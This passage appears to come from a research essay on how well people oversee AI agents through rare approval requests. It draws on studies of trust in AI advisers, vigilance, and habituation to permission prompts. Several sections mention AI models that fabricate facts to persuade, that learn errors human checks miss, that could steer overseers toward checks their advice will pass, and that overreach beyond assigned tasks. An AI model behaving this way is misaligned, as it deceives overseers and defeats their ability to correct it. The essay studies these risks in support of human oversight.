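Deference queries may well meet the first condition, since database faults have causes and the logs usually contain signs of them. But the agent sends a query because the fault matches nothing in its records, so nobody may have learned to read those signs. Kahneman and Klein mention a comparable case, in which firefighters were in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The laws of physics still determined what happened to the building, but the firefighters' experience had not taught them what to expect.

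The second condition fails for most of the queries considered here, because they are few and their outcomes stay hidden. Drills could help, since the fire commanders had learned partly from imagined fires. A team could rehearse faults whose answers it already knows, which would give the engineer rapid feedback on those faults but not on ones nobody anticipated.

She does have expertise of another kind. Ten years of on-call work have taught her how databases fail, since she can see within minutes whether most repairs worked. That doesn't make her a good judge of the agent's advice, and people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and regard it as normal. Auditors, for example, may judge a firm's accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well.

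She also can't rely on how sure she feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people too confident. An agent could easily produce this effect by giving four reasons that all come from the same faulty log.

Her doubts about the agent's account should carry more weight than her reassurance. Kahneman and Klein count noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of genuine expertise, so if something in the account strikes her as odd, she may be picking up a real departure from what databases normally do. Finding nothing odd is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

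### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI adviser is when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation.

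The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

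Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in experiment 1, which had 123 students, but not in experiment 2, which had 128. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question that the participant was very unsure about.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made the test harder for the adviser. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always supported a wrong answer. About half of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer.

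The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

People who received feedback followed the reliable adviser much more often than the unreliable one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In experiment 3, people without feedback followed the unreliable adviser slightly more often, though chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.35). Almost half of those with the unreliable adviser gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of and followed its advice, although it had just been wrong four times in a row.

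Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since people without feedback trusted every adviser about as much as people with feedback trusted the reliable one. Experiment 4 also fits it. All 386 adults in that experiment received feedback, and some of the advisers were other participants. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with a language model adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser.

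Feedback protected people from a bad adviser, but in Experiment 3 it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Among people whose adviser had always been right before, 67% accepted its final, false claim if they had received feedback, compared with 38% if they hadn't. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in groups of about 50. Proof of the adviser's good record seems to have made people more willing to give up something they knew.

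That matters for deference queries because a hundred correct answers about ordinary faults would be poor evidence that an answer about an unfamiliar fault is correct. An engineer who had seen all hundred confirmed might be less likely to catch an error in that answer than a colleague who had seen none confirmed.

The adviser in these experiments was probably harder to resist than a well-meaning agent, because it was trying to persuade people and could lie, while an agent that sends a deference query admits that it is unsure. Participants also earned nothing for being right. But they had only a few short conversations with older models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

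Participants who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were more accurate at first but not clearly harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about professionals. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which fits Buçinca and colleagues' finding that such people gained most from cognitive forcing.

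### Noticing a false claim

People without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues examined cases where the adviser disagreed with the participant in their first conversation, before the adviser had a track record. In experiments 1 and 2 combined, participants adopted the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% of the time when it was false. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, roughly twice the figure from Berger and colleagues' pooled data.

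People had been very confident about these questions. On the fifth, which they were unsure about, the advantage disappeared. In experiment 1, the adviser persuaded people 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that truth gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident.

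The result is less solid than these figures suggest. It came from exploratory analyses and didn't recur in the first conversations of experiment 3's no-feedback groups, where true answers succeeded 65% of the time and false ones 59%. Some of the overall advantage also came from a dozen conversations in which the model gave up defending a false answer. Without those conversations, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

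If the link is real, it is a problem for deference queries. People could catch false claims about things they already knew well, but an engineer facing an unfamiliar fault has few firm beliefs that a false claim would contradict.

Even when people resisted false claims, they learned nothing about the adviser's reliability. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, people who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. By the fifth conversation, the two advisers were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

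Participants' opinions of the adviser were a little better informed than their behaviour. After experiment 2, they correctly reported that the reliable adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others. Even with feedback, in experiment 1, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just taken its advice. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor guide to what an overseer will approve.

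### Reasons against a bare answer

Experiment 3 also comes close to testing explanations without feedback, since some people heard the adviser's arguments and others saw only its answer. The table covers only people who received no feedback, and only the rounds among the first four in which the adviser disagreed with them.

| | Adopted a true answer | Adopted a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-line answer | 25% | 32% |
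| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

People who saw only the answer couldn't tell true answers from false ones. Conversation raised d′, which measures this ability, from about −0.2 to about 0.9. It also made people much more willing to accept answers in general, so they accepted more false answers and many more true ones. Whether this helps an overseer depends on how harmful it is to accept a false answer compared with rejecting a true one.

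Some of the improvement may not come from the arguments, because the same advisers made all the true claims and people may have warmed to them over the four rounds. In the final round, where people were confidently right and the adviser was wrong, conversation only did harm. Without feedback, 38% to 48% of people adopted the false answer after a conversation, compared with 16% to 19% after a one-line message.

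### Judging an adviser by agreement

Earlier experiments had given more hopeful results. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Jones and colleagues describe work in which Yaniv and Kleinberger had people guess the years of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimate and range. People learned to tell good advisers from bad ones even when nobody told them the correct dates.

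Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested several clues that could have made this possible. An adviser who places an event between 1100 and 2020 obviously has little idea when it happened, and one who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong. An answer of 1778 may prompt a vague memory that the constitution dates from about then. An adviser who can only choose between two options, as the agent does when it recommends switching or waiting, reveals much less. A language model can also give plausible reasons for a bad answer.

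Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use their own confidence in place of feedback when judging an adviser. If an adviser contradicts an answer you are certain of, you have good reason to think less of the adviser, but you learn little from the disagreement if you were guessing.

In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Each person completed 500 trials and repeatedly encountered four virtual advisers, two of them right 80% of the time and two right 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Overall, people rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, with no sign that this depended on feedback. But in the group without feedback alone, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07),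 so these ratings are only suggestive.

The arithmetic shows why learning from agreement is slow. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-choice question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Participants were right about 71% of the time without advice, so they should agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of trials and with a 60% accurate adviser on about 54%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. Somebody who only counted agreements would need about 260 cases with each adviser for the 8-point gap to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Giving more weight to cases where they felt sure would reduce that number, but an engineer who answers four queries a year would still see too few cases to tell the advisers apart.

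The formula also helps explain why Jones and colleagues' participants learned so little. The researchers chose questions so that each person had been wrong on exactly half of the first four. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy, and every adviser did agree with people exactly half the time. Jones and colleagues name this as a possible reason for the different results. It made their test harsh, because it removed a clue that people might use in everyday life.

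An engineer facing an unfamiliar fault can learn little about an agent's reliability from whether she agrees with it. If her own judgment would be no better than a coin toss, her agreement isn't evidence that the agent is right. Her opinion also isn't independent of the recommendation, because she reads the recommendation first. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people misjudge advisers in predictable ways when their own errors are correlated with the advisers' errors. An engineer who takes her first impression from the agent's message will tend to agree with it, and may then trust the agent more because they agree.

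*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who got to know two advisers and then chose which one to consult. Without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisers who agreed with them. When they had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while some people without feedback preferred the accurate adviser and others the agreeable one.

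### Advice of unstated quality

If the engineer can't learn the agent's record herself, somebody could tell her what it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested something close to this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives). They showed each of 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over" or "more likely under", and could then revise their estimate. The researchers told half the participants how they had trained the AI and how often it was right, and told the other half nothing about its quality.

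On average, people's beliefs shifted 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They hardly shifted when the AI confirmed a strong belief, shifted moderately when people had been unsure, and shifted most when the AI contradicted a strong belief.

Participants made their largest shifts in cases where the laws of probability justify only modest ones. Suppose the AI is known to be right 80% of the time for both age groups. A person who starts at 50% should move to 80% after "more likely over", a shift of 30 points. A person who starts at 5% should move only to about 17%, because strong prior evidence should outweigh advice that is sometimes wrong.

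The same pattern appeared in both groups, so telling people the AI's accuracy did not make them weigh its verdicts as the laws of probability require. Kovach and colleagues gave participants verdicts without explanations, and explanations might have changed the result. But the result is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that participants readily abandoned answers they were 95% sure of. An engineer with good reasons to wait may still abandon them when the agent recommends switching.

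A stated accuracy rate also has to be based on data. The firm that supplies the agent could pool queries from thousands of customers, but if the customers' engineers approve nearly every switch, the pooled records won't show which switches were needless either.

### Something to check at the time

An overseer who can't learn an adviser's track record has to judge each piece of advice on its own evidence. An explanation can help her do that only if it gives her something she can check before the deadline, and only if the result could count against the advice.

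Most of the reassuring facts in the agent's message fail the second test. The backup would have passed its health check whether or not the main database was about to recover, so if the engineer put the chance of recovery at 20% before she looked, her estimate should still be 20% afterwards.

Suppose instead that the agent writes: "If the main database is recovering, its backlog of unfinished writes will be shrinking. This graph shows the backlog." Say the backlog shrinks in 90% of faults that soon clear by themselves and in 5% of those that don't. If the engineer sees that it is shrinking, the chance of recovery rises from 20% to about 82%. If she sees that it isn't, the chance falls to about 3%. With the losses assumed earlier, her threshold for refusing was about 77%, so she should refuse if the backlog is shrinking and approve if it isn't.

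Nobody could measure those percentages for a fault that has never occurred. But the engineer knows why a shrinking backlog is a good sign, because she has watched database repairs succeed or fail for years. The explanation lets her rely on that experience instead of having to judge the agent, on which she has had no feedback.

Specific predictions can help in a similar way. If the agent says "the main database will stay down for at least 20 minutes", she can check the claim against what she knows, as participants could check the dates given by Yaniv and Kleinberger's advisers. She cannot check "switching is the safer option" in this way.

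The weakness of this approach is that the agent chooses what she looks at. The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to make errors that people's usual checks missed, and an agent trained on overseers' approval could learn to suggest checks that its advice will pass. Her team could guard against this by deciding in advance which readings an engineer should see before any switch, whatever the agent recommends. But the list may omit the reading that matters for a fault nobody foresaw.

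## Rare queries and single-shot decisions

The agent wakes the engineer with a deference query perhaps once every four months, because it asks less often as it learns. She gets no warning before the query, and once she approves the switch, she can't recover the six minutes of orders. Her situation meets three separate conditions. A query is rare if it comes long after the previous one, and unexpected if the overseer had no warning of it. A decision is single-shot if no later round lets the overseer correct an error or average it out.

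### Three conditions that come apart

The conditions coincide at 02:40, but other requests have some without the rest.

| Request | Rare | Unexpected | Mistake can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every January, on a date in the calendar, the agent asks her to review its permissions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every evening at six, it asks to erase closed customer accounts for good | No | No | No |
| Several times a week, at any hour, it asks to restart a stuck service | No | Yes | Yes |
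| At 02:40, it asks to switch to the backup | Yes | Yes | No |

Aviation researchers make a similar distinction. In a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) classify events separately by severity, frequency and whether anyone expected them. On their definition, a frequent event can still be unexpected, and so can the absence of a routine one, as when a nightly backup report doesn't arrive.

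The evening erasures show that "no second round" has two parts. The decision can't be undone, and its errors can't average out over later decisions. Only the first applies to the engineer when the errors are small, because she can't undo an erasure but makes many of them. If each evening carries a 10% chance of a mistake that costs $100, the loss over 250 evenings will be about $2,500 and will seldom exceed $3,500. If each evening instead carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the business, the chance of ruin over 250 evenings is 22%, and the good evenings can't make up for it.

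An engineer who cares only about the average loss should use the same threshold for approving an action whether she faces the decision once or a thousand times. But if she faces it only once, she loses the chance to find out that her threshold, or her way of reading the agent's messages, was wrong. Customers of the firm that supplies the agent may answer thousands of such queries a year, so the losses average out for the firm even though they don't for her shop.

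### Watching for one failure

Psychologists have studied rare events mostly by asking people to watch for them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

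Those failures recurred, so participants had several chances to learn that the routine could fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, so participants had no earlier failure to learn from. The study compared three groups.

| What participants did | When more of them noticed the failure or signal |
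|---|---|
| Steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines | In the first ten minutes rather than the last ten |
| Monitored the engines only | No difference |
| Watched a simple display | In the first ten minutes rather than the last ten |

People with all three flight tasks were also worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines under manual control. Workload can't fully explain the decline over time, because people who watched only a simple display also declined. A lack of other work can't fully explain it either, because people who watched only the engines did not decline.

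*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) found the same decline outside the cockpit, in people who sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They described the watching as demanding and stressful.

### Searching for something that is seldom there

In a related line of research, people look at a picture and decide whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target was present. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect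 with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

Most researchers explain the effect with two thresholds. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up the search sooner. In the terms used earlier for judging advice, their criterion rises while their sensitivity (d′) changes little.

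A higher criterion is partly a sensible response to rare mistakes. If a missed mistake and a needless refusal carry equal losses, the best criterion for the engineers with advice only was 1.08, because 20% of recommendations were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the best criterion would be ln(99) divided by their d′ of 1.28, or about 3.6, and an engineer using it would reject fewer than one in a hundred of the wrong recommendations. An overseer who almost never catches the agent's mistakes may therefore be using the best criterion for equal losses. That criterion is too high when a missed mistake does far more harm than a needless refusal, as with a missed cancer or bomb.

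Higher rewards only partly correct the tendency to miss rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but how often a target appeared still had more influence than its reward. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also produced more false alarms.

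Feedback seems to contribute to people's reluctance to report rare targets. In experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), rarity increased this reluctance only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. A long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers apparently teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, they learn the base rate less well, and in some classification tasks they even become more willing to report the rare category.

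Mind wandering may also partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the screens whether they had been thinking about something else. The T appeared on 10% of screens for one group and 50% for the other. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses. Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering. People missed rare targets more often even though they received no feedback, so the effect does not depend on feedback in every task.

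### When the agent raises the alarm

The engineer was asleep at 02:40 when the agent noticed the fault and woke her, so the decline in vigilance over a session doesn't affect whether she notices the query. It matters for faults the agent fails to report. An overseer who must catch those by watching a dashboard is in the same position as Molloy and Parasuraman's participants, and having other work to do will probably make her worse at it.

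Queries and wrong recommendations can be rare independently of each other, and the research on rare targets applies mainly to rare wrong recommendations. An agent that sends three queries a year and gives bad advice in one of them has rare queries but frequent errors, while an agent that sends 200 requests a day and gives bad advice in one has frequent queries but rare errors. The low-prevalence effect depends on the share of cases in which the target is present, so it predicts trouble with the 200 daily requests but very little about the three yearly queries.

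An agent asks for help when it is unsure, so its advice should be wrong more often in deference queries than in its ordinary work. An engineer who trusts the agent as much in these queries as in its ordinary work will set her criterion too high. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time on routine actions and 70% of the time when it defers. With a d′ of 1.28 and equal losses, her best criterion is about 3.6 for routine actions (ln(99/1)/1.28) and about 0.66 for the queries (ln(70/30)/1.28). If the data exist, the agent could help by stating that its advice has been wrong more often in such queries.

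Once awake, she also searches the logs for a sign that the recommendation is wrong, much as a baggage screener searches the image of a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays in view until the screener moves on, unlike the brief signals in vigilance experiments. The logs stay in view too, so whether she finds the sign depends on when she stops looking. She may stop early if past queries have led her to expect that nothing is wrong.

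She probably doesn't get the feedback that would teach her this in a laboratory. But if she takes the shop's recovery after each switch as proof that the advice was right, she gets a series of false "nothing wrong" signals, which could raise her criterion the same way real ones do.

These experiments don't measure what an engineer forgets over four months, because their gaps are much shorter. In Wolfe and colleagues' rarest condition, one picture in 100 contained a target, so a person who spent five seconds on each picture would see a target about every eight minutes. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, the failure came within half an hour. Over four months, an engineer can forget where the backup's logs are, what the agent's messages look like and which of the agent's claims she once learned to check.

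### Emergencies that pilots saw coming

Airline pilots rarely face real emergencies but train for them regularly, so researchers can vary how expected an emergency is while keeping the pilots' experience the same. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the events as an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off.

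In a study of 18 pilots, all responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner describes emergency drills as exercises in which people know what is coming and when. Geven adds that people have to learn to recognize an emergency in its different forms, and that such drills don't teach this.

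The sample was only eighteen pilots, but they were experts doing their own job. The comparison doesn't separate surprise from unfamiliarity, because an emergency at an unexpected moment also looks different from the one in the drill. It does show that rarity alone was not the obstacle, because when they knew what was coming, the same pilots made no mistakes handling events they might never meet in service.

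Hancock and colleagues separate surprise from startle, a reflex lasting milliseconds to seconds. Surprise lasts longer and arises when events contradict what a person expected. In a simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more strongly startled also processed information more slowly. A pager going off at 02:40 may well startle the engineer, but that would take up a few of her 240 seconds. Surprise could delay her longer if she spends the first two minutes on the explanation that would be right for an ordinary outage.

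The pilots had to work out what was happening from their instruments, and they failed. The engineer has some of that work done for her, because the agent tells her that the main database has stopped confirming orders and that the error matches nothing in its records. If this description is right, she can skip the step at which the pilots went wrong. If the agent has misread the fault, she starts from its mistake and has less reason to look for another explanation than a pilot who can see that the dials conflict.

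An explanation can help people handle surprise by describing how the situation differs from the nearest familiar one. For example, "This looks like last year's disk failure, but the disks are healthy" warns an operator that her usual response to a disk failure may be wrong. A study would miss this benefit if it told participants what sort of fault was coming, because they would be prepared for it, like pilots in a drill.

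### What fifty tasks in a row do to people

Ordinary experiments on AI advice have none of these conditions. Participants know that another case is coming, and each error is one of many. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) list earlier studies that gave people between 20 and 50 tasks, and ask whether the number of tasks caused the overreliance. Tired or bored participants might stop thinking and copy the AI.

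Their own experiment had 47 participants, who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and for some participants coloured highlights showed which words had influenced it. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, and shuffled the order. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others got one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart.

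The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10 over the single sitting, according to the researchers' fitted lines. Overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. The biographies appeared in random order, so harder ones at the end can't explain the rise.

People also accepted more of the right predictions as the series went on. For people without explanations, a rough calculation from the fitted lines gives a d′ of about 0.9 at both ends of the series, while the criterion doubled from about 0.35 to 0.70. So they could still tell right predictions from wrong ones about as well as before, but they were more willing to accept both. This isn't necessarily laziness, because they were moving towards the best criterion, which would have been about 1.6 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, with equal losses from both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues similarly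 suggest that people may simply come to trust an AI over time, however researchers present the tasks.

Comparing one long session with ten short ones did not settle the matter. Participants' overall overreliance did not differ significantly between the two. In a separate analysis by block, people with short sessions were more overreliant on average, the opposite of the prediction. Their overreliance rose over the series if they had explanations and fell slightly if they didn't. This second analysis used one average per block for each of the four conditions, or 40 averages, so it could not account for differences between individuals. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, which suggests that ten short sessions were no less tiresome than one long one.

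The 47% may be the most useful figure here for single-shot decisions, because people accepted that share of the wrong predictions in the first block, before 50 tasks could have tired them. A long series may add to overreliance, but most of it would probably remain if people made only one decision.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change over an even shorter series of trials. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. A control group had no AI. The other groups got an AI recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other readings, or the tools without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice trials with feedback and then ten test trials without it.

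The criterion in this study is how much evidence a person needs before saying that the theme is present, not before rejecting advice. It was lower in all three groups that received recommendations than in the control group, by 0.19 for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for one with an explanation. The group that had only the tools did not differ significantly from the control group. Overall accuracy was similar across groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

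People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between practice and test. The end of feedback at that point could have changed how people judged, but the control group lost feedback too and showed no such shift. Something about the repeated recommendations seems to have lowered the criterion. People who knew more about the task performed better but were no less affected, although all of them were laypeople.

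The average over 20 such trials is the wrong measure for an engineer who answers three queries a year. Repetition can't have shifted her first answer, and any later shift may wear off in the four months between queries. The early trials of an ordinary experiment are therefore a better guide to her behavior than the late ones, though participants on the first trial still know that nineteen more will follow.

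### Requests that come every few seconds

People who use AI agents today are more likely to get too many requests than too few. Coding agents ask for permission to run commands and change files, sometimes dozens of times an hour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They also cite a 93% approval rate among users for requests from the coding agent Claude Code.

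Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

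This is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequence. But the 93% doesn't measure habituation, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A researcher has to know which requests were bad to tell careless approval from justified approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask"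 or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Every action | AI filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who judged every action spent about eight seconds on each, but they could often distinguish necessary actions from overreaching ones. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Some of the overreaching actions they approved were harmless. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Without that action, the approval rate for overreaching actions falls to 32%.

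People who had set their own rules saw 40% fewer requests than those who judged every action, but approved more of the overreaching ones. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions came back to them. Part of the gap arises because the people most opposed to an action could ban it in advance and never see the request. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in this group even counting those that were banned. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the gap.

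We can't infer the engineer's behaviour at 02:40 from these figures, because habituation requires repetition and four months of silence have given her nothing to get used to. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% of the software practitioners said they check a request more closely when it is unexpected, and 76.6% said they do so when it would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges. Respondents may have described themselves as more careful than they are, but their answers suggest that they are less likely to approve unusual requests by reflex.

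The engineer can still judge badly even though she is not habituated. A practitioner who sees 50 requests a day knows what a normal one looks like and can notice when one is excessive, but the engineer has no such standard for faults that have never happened. Researchers who generalize from routine requests could therefore overestimate both her carelessness and her competence.

Habituation does matter if the rare query looks like the frequent ones. Suppose the shop's agent asks for 50 routine approvals a day and sends its deference query in the same window, with the same two buttons. An engineer who has clicked "approve" 6,000 times in four months may click it again before reading what is different. Giving deference queries a distinct form would help only as long as the agent used that form for nothing else.

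The agent's history may also matter, because an engineer who started working with it when it was new might have answered many easy queries in the first months and got into the habit of approving them before queries became rare. These studies each covered a single session or survey, so they can't show whether the habit fades during the long gaps between queries or returns with the first familiar message.

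## Whether results from simplified studies carry over

External validity is the extent to which a cause-and-effect relationship found in one experiment still holds when the people, the setting, the treatment or the way researchers measure the result changes. This follows the usual definition, which *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) quotes from a 2002 textbook by Shadish and colleagues. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure in German patients may not do so in Mexican patients, whose diet and working conditions differ. Internal validity, by contrast, is whether the treatment caused the observed difference in the original experiment.

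No experiment is externally valid for every purpose, so its validity has to be judged against a specific target situation. Here the people are on-call engineers, the setting is a four-minute deadline at night, the treatment is the agent's message, and the measure is what the shop loses. An experiment in which crowd workers judge hotel reviews and earn a few cents for accuracy differs from this target in all four respects.

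### Direction and size

An effect can keep its direction in a new setting without keeping its size. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) say an effect has exact external validity if repeating the experiment elsewhere would produce an effect of the same size, and sign-congruent external validity if it would produce one in the same direction. Exact validity implies sign-congruent validity, but not the reverse. If an explanation adds ten correct decisions per hundred in the laboratory and one in practice, its effect has only sign-congruent validity.

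A designer choosing between two explanations that take equally long to read needs to know only which is better, so it is enough for the direction of a simplified study's result to carry over. Deciding whether an explanation is worth reading at all requires knowing the size of its benefit. With the losses assumed earlier, a needless switch costs the shop $1,800 and each minute of delay costs $300. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time, an engineer who approves it without reading an explanation loses $360 per query on average. An explanation that takes a minute to read must prevent more than 83% of that loss to pay for itself. If the advice were wrong half the time, she would lose $900 on average, and the explanation would need to prevent just over a third of that.

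Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build a general method on the same idea. They compare the best possible score using everything known about each case with the best possible score using only how common each outcome is. If the gap is small, no explanation can add much to good judgement. They also work out how much of the gap people already close without an explanation.

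Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments, both simplified, shows that the effect of explanations on accuracy varies so much between tasks that neither result could have been predicted from the other. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Explanations had more room to help in the first experiment because people are bad at spotting fake reviews but good at telling whether a review is positive.

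### What application-grounded studies require

An application-grounded study is an experiment that uses the real task, real users and the measure of success used in practice. The term comes from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who contrasted such studies with experiments on simplified tasks and with purely computational tests of an explanation's properties.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, add real data to this list, and a comparison that isolates the explanation's effect. They criticise a 2018 study for lacking such a comparison. In that study, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether patients were at risk of low blood oxygen, either alone or with an AI's predictions and explanations. They did better with the AI, but the predictions might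 have helped just as much without the explanations.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two application-grounded studies of fraud detection reached different conclusions with the same three professional analysts, who reviewed orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's software scores every order for risk, approves those with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to people. This resembles a deference query in that people see only the cases the system can't settle.

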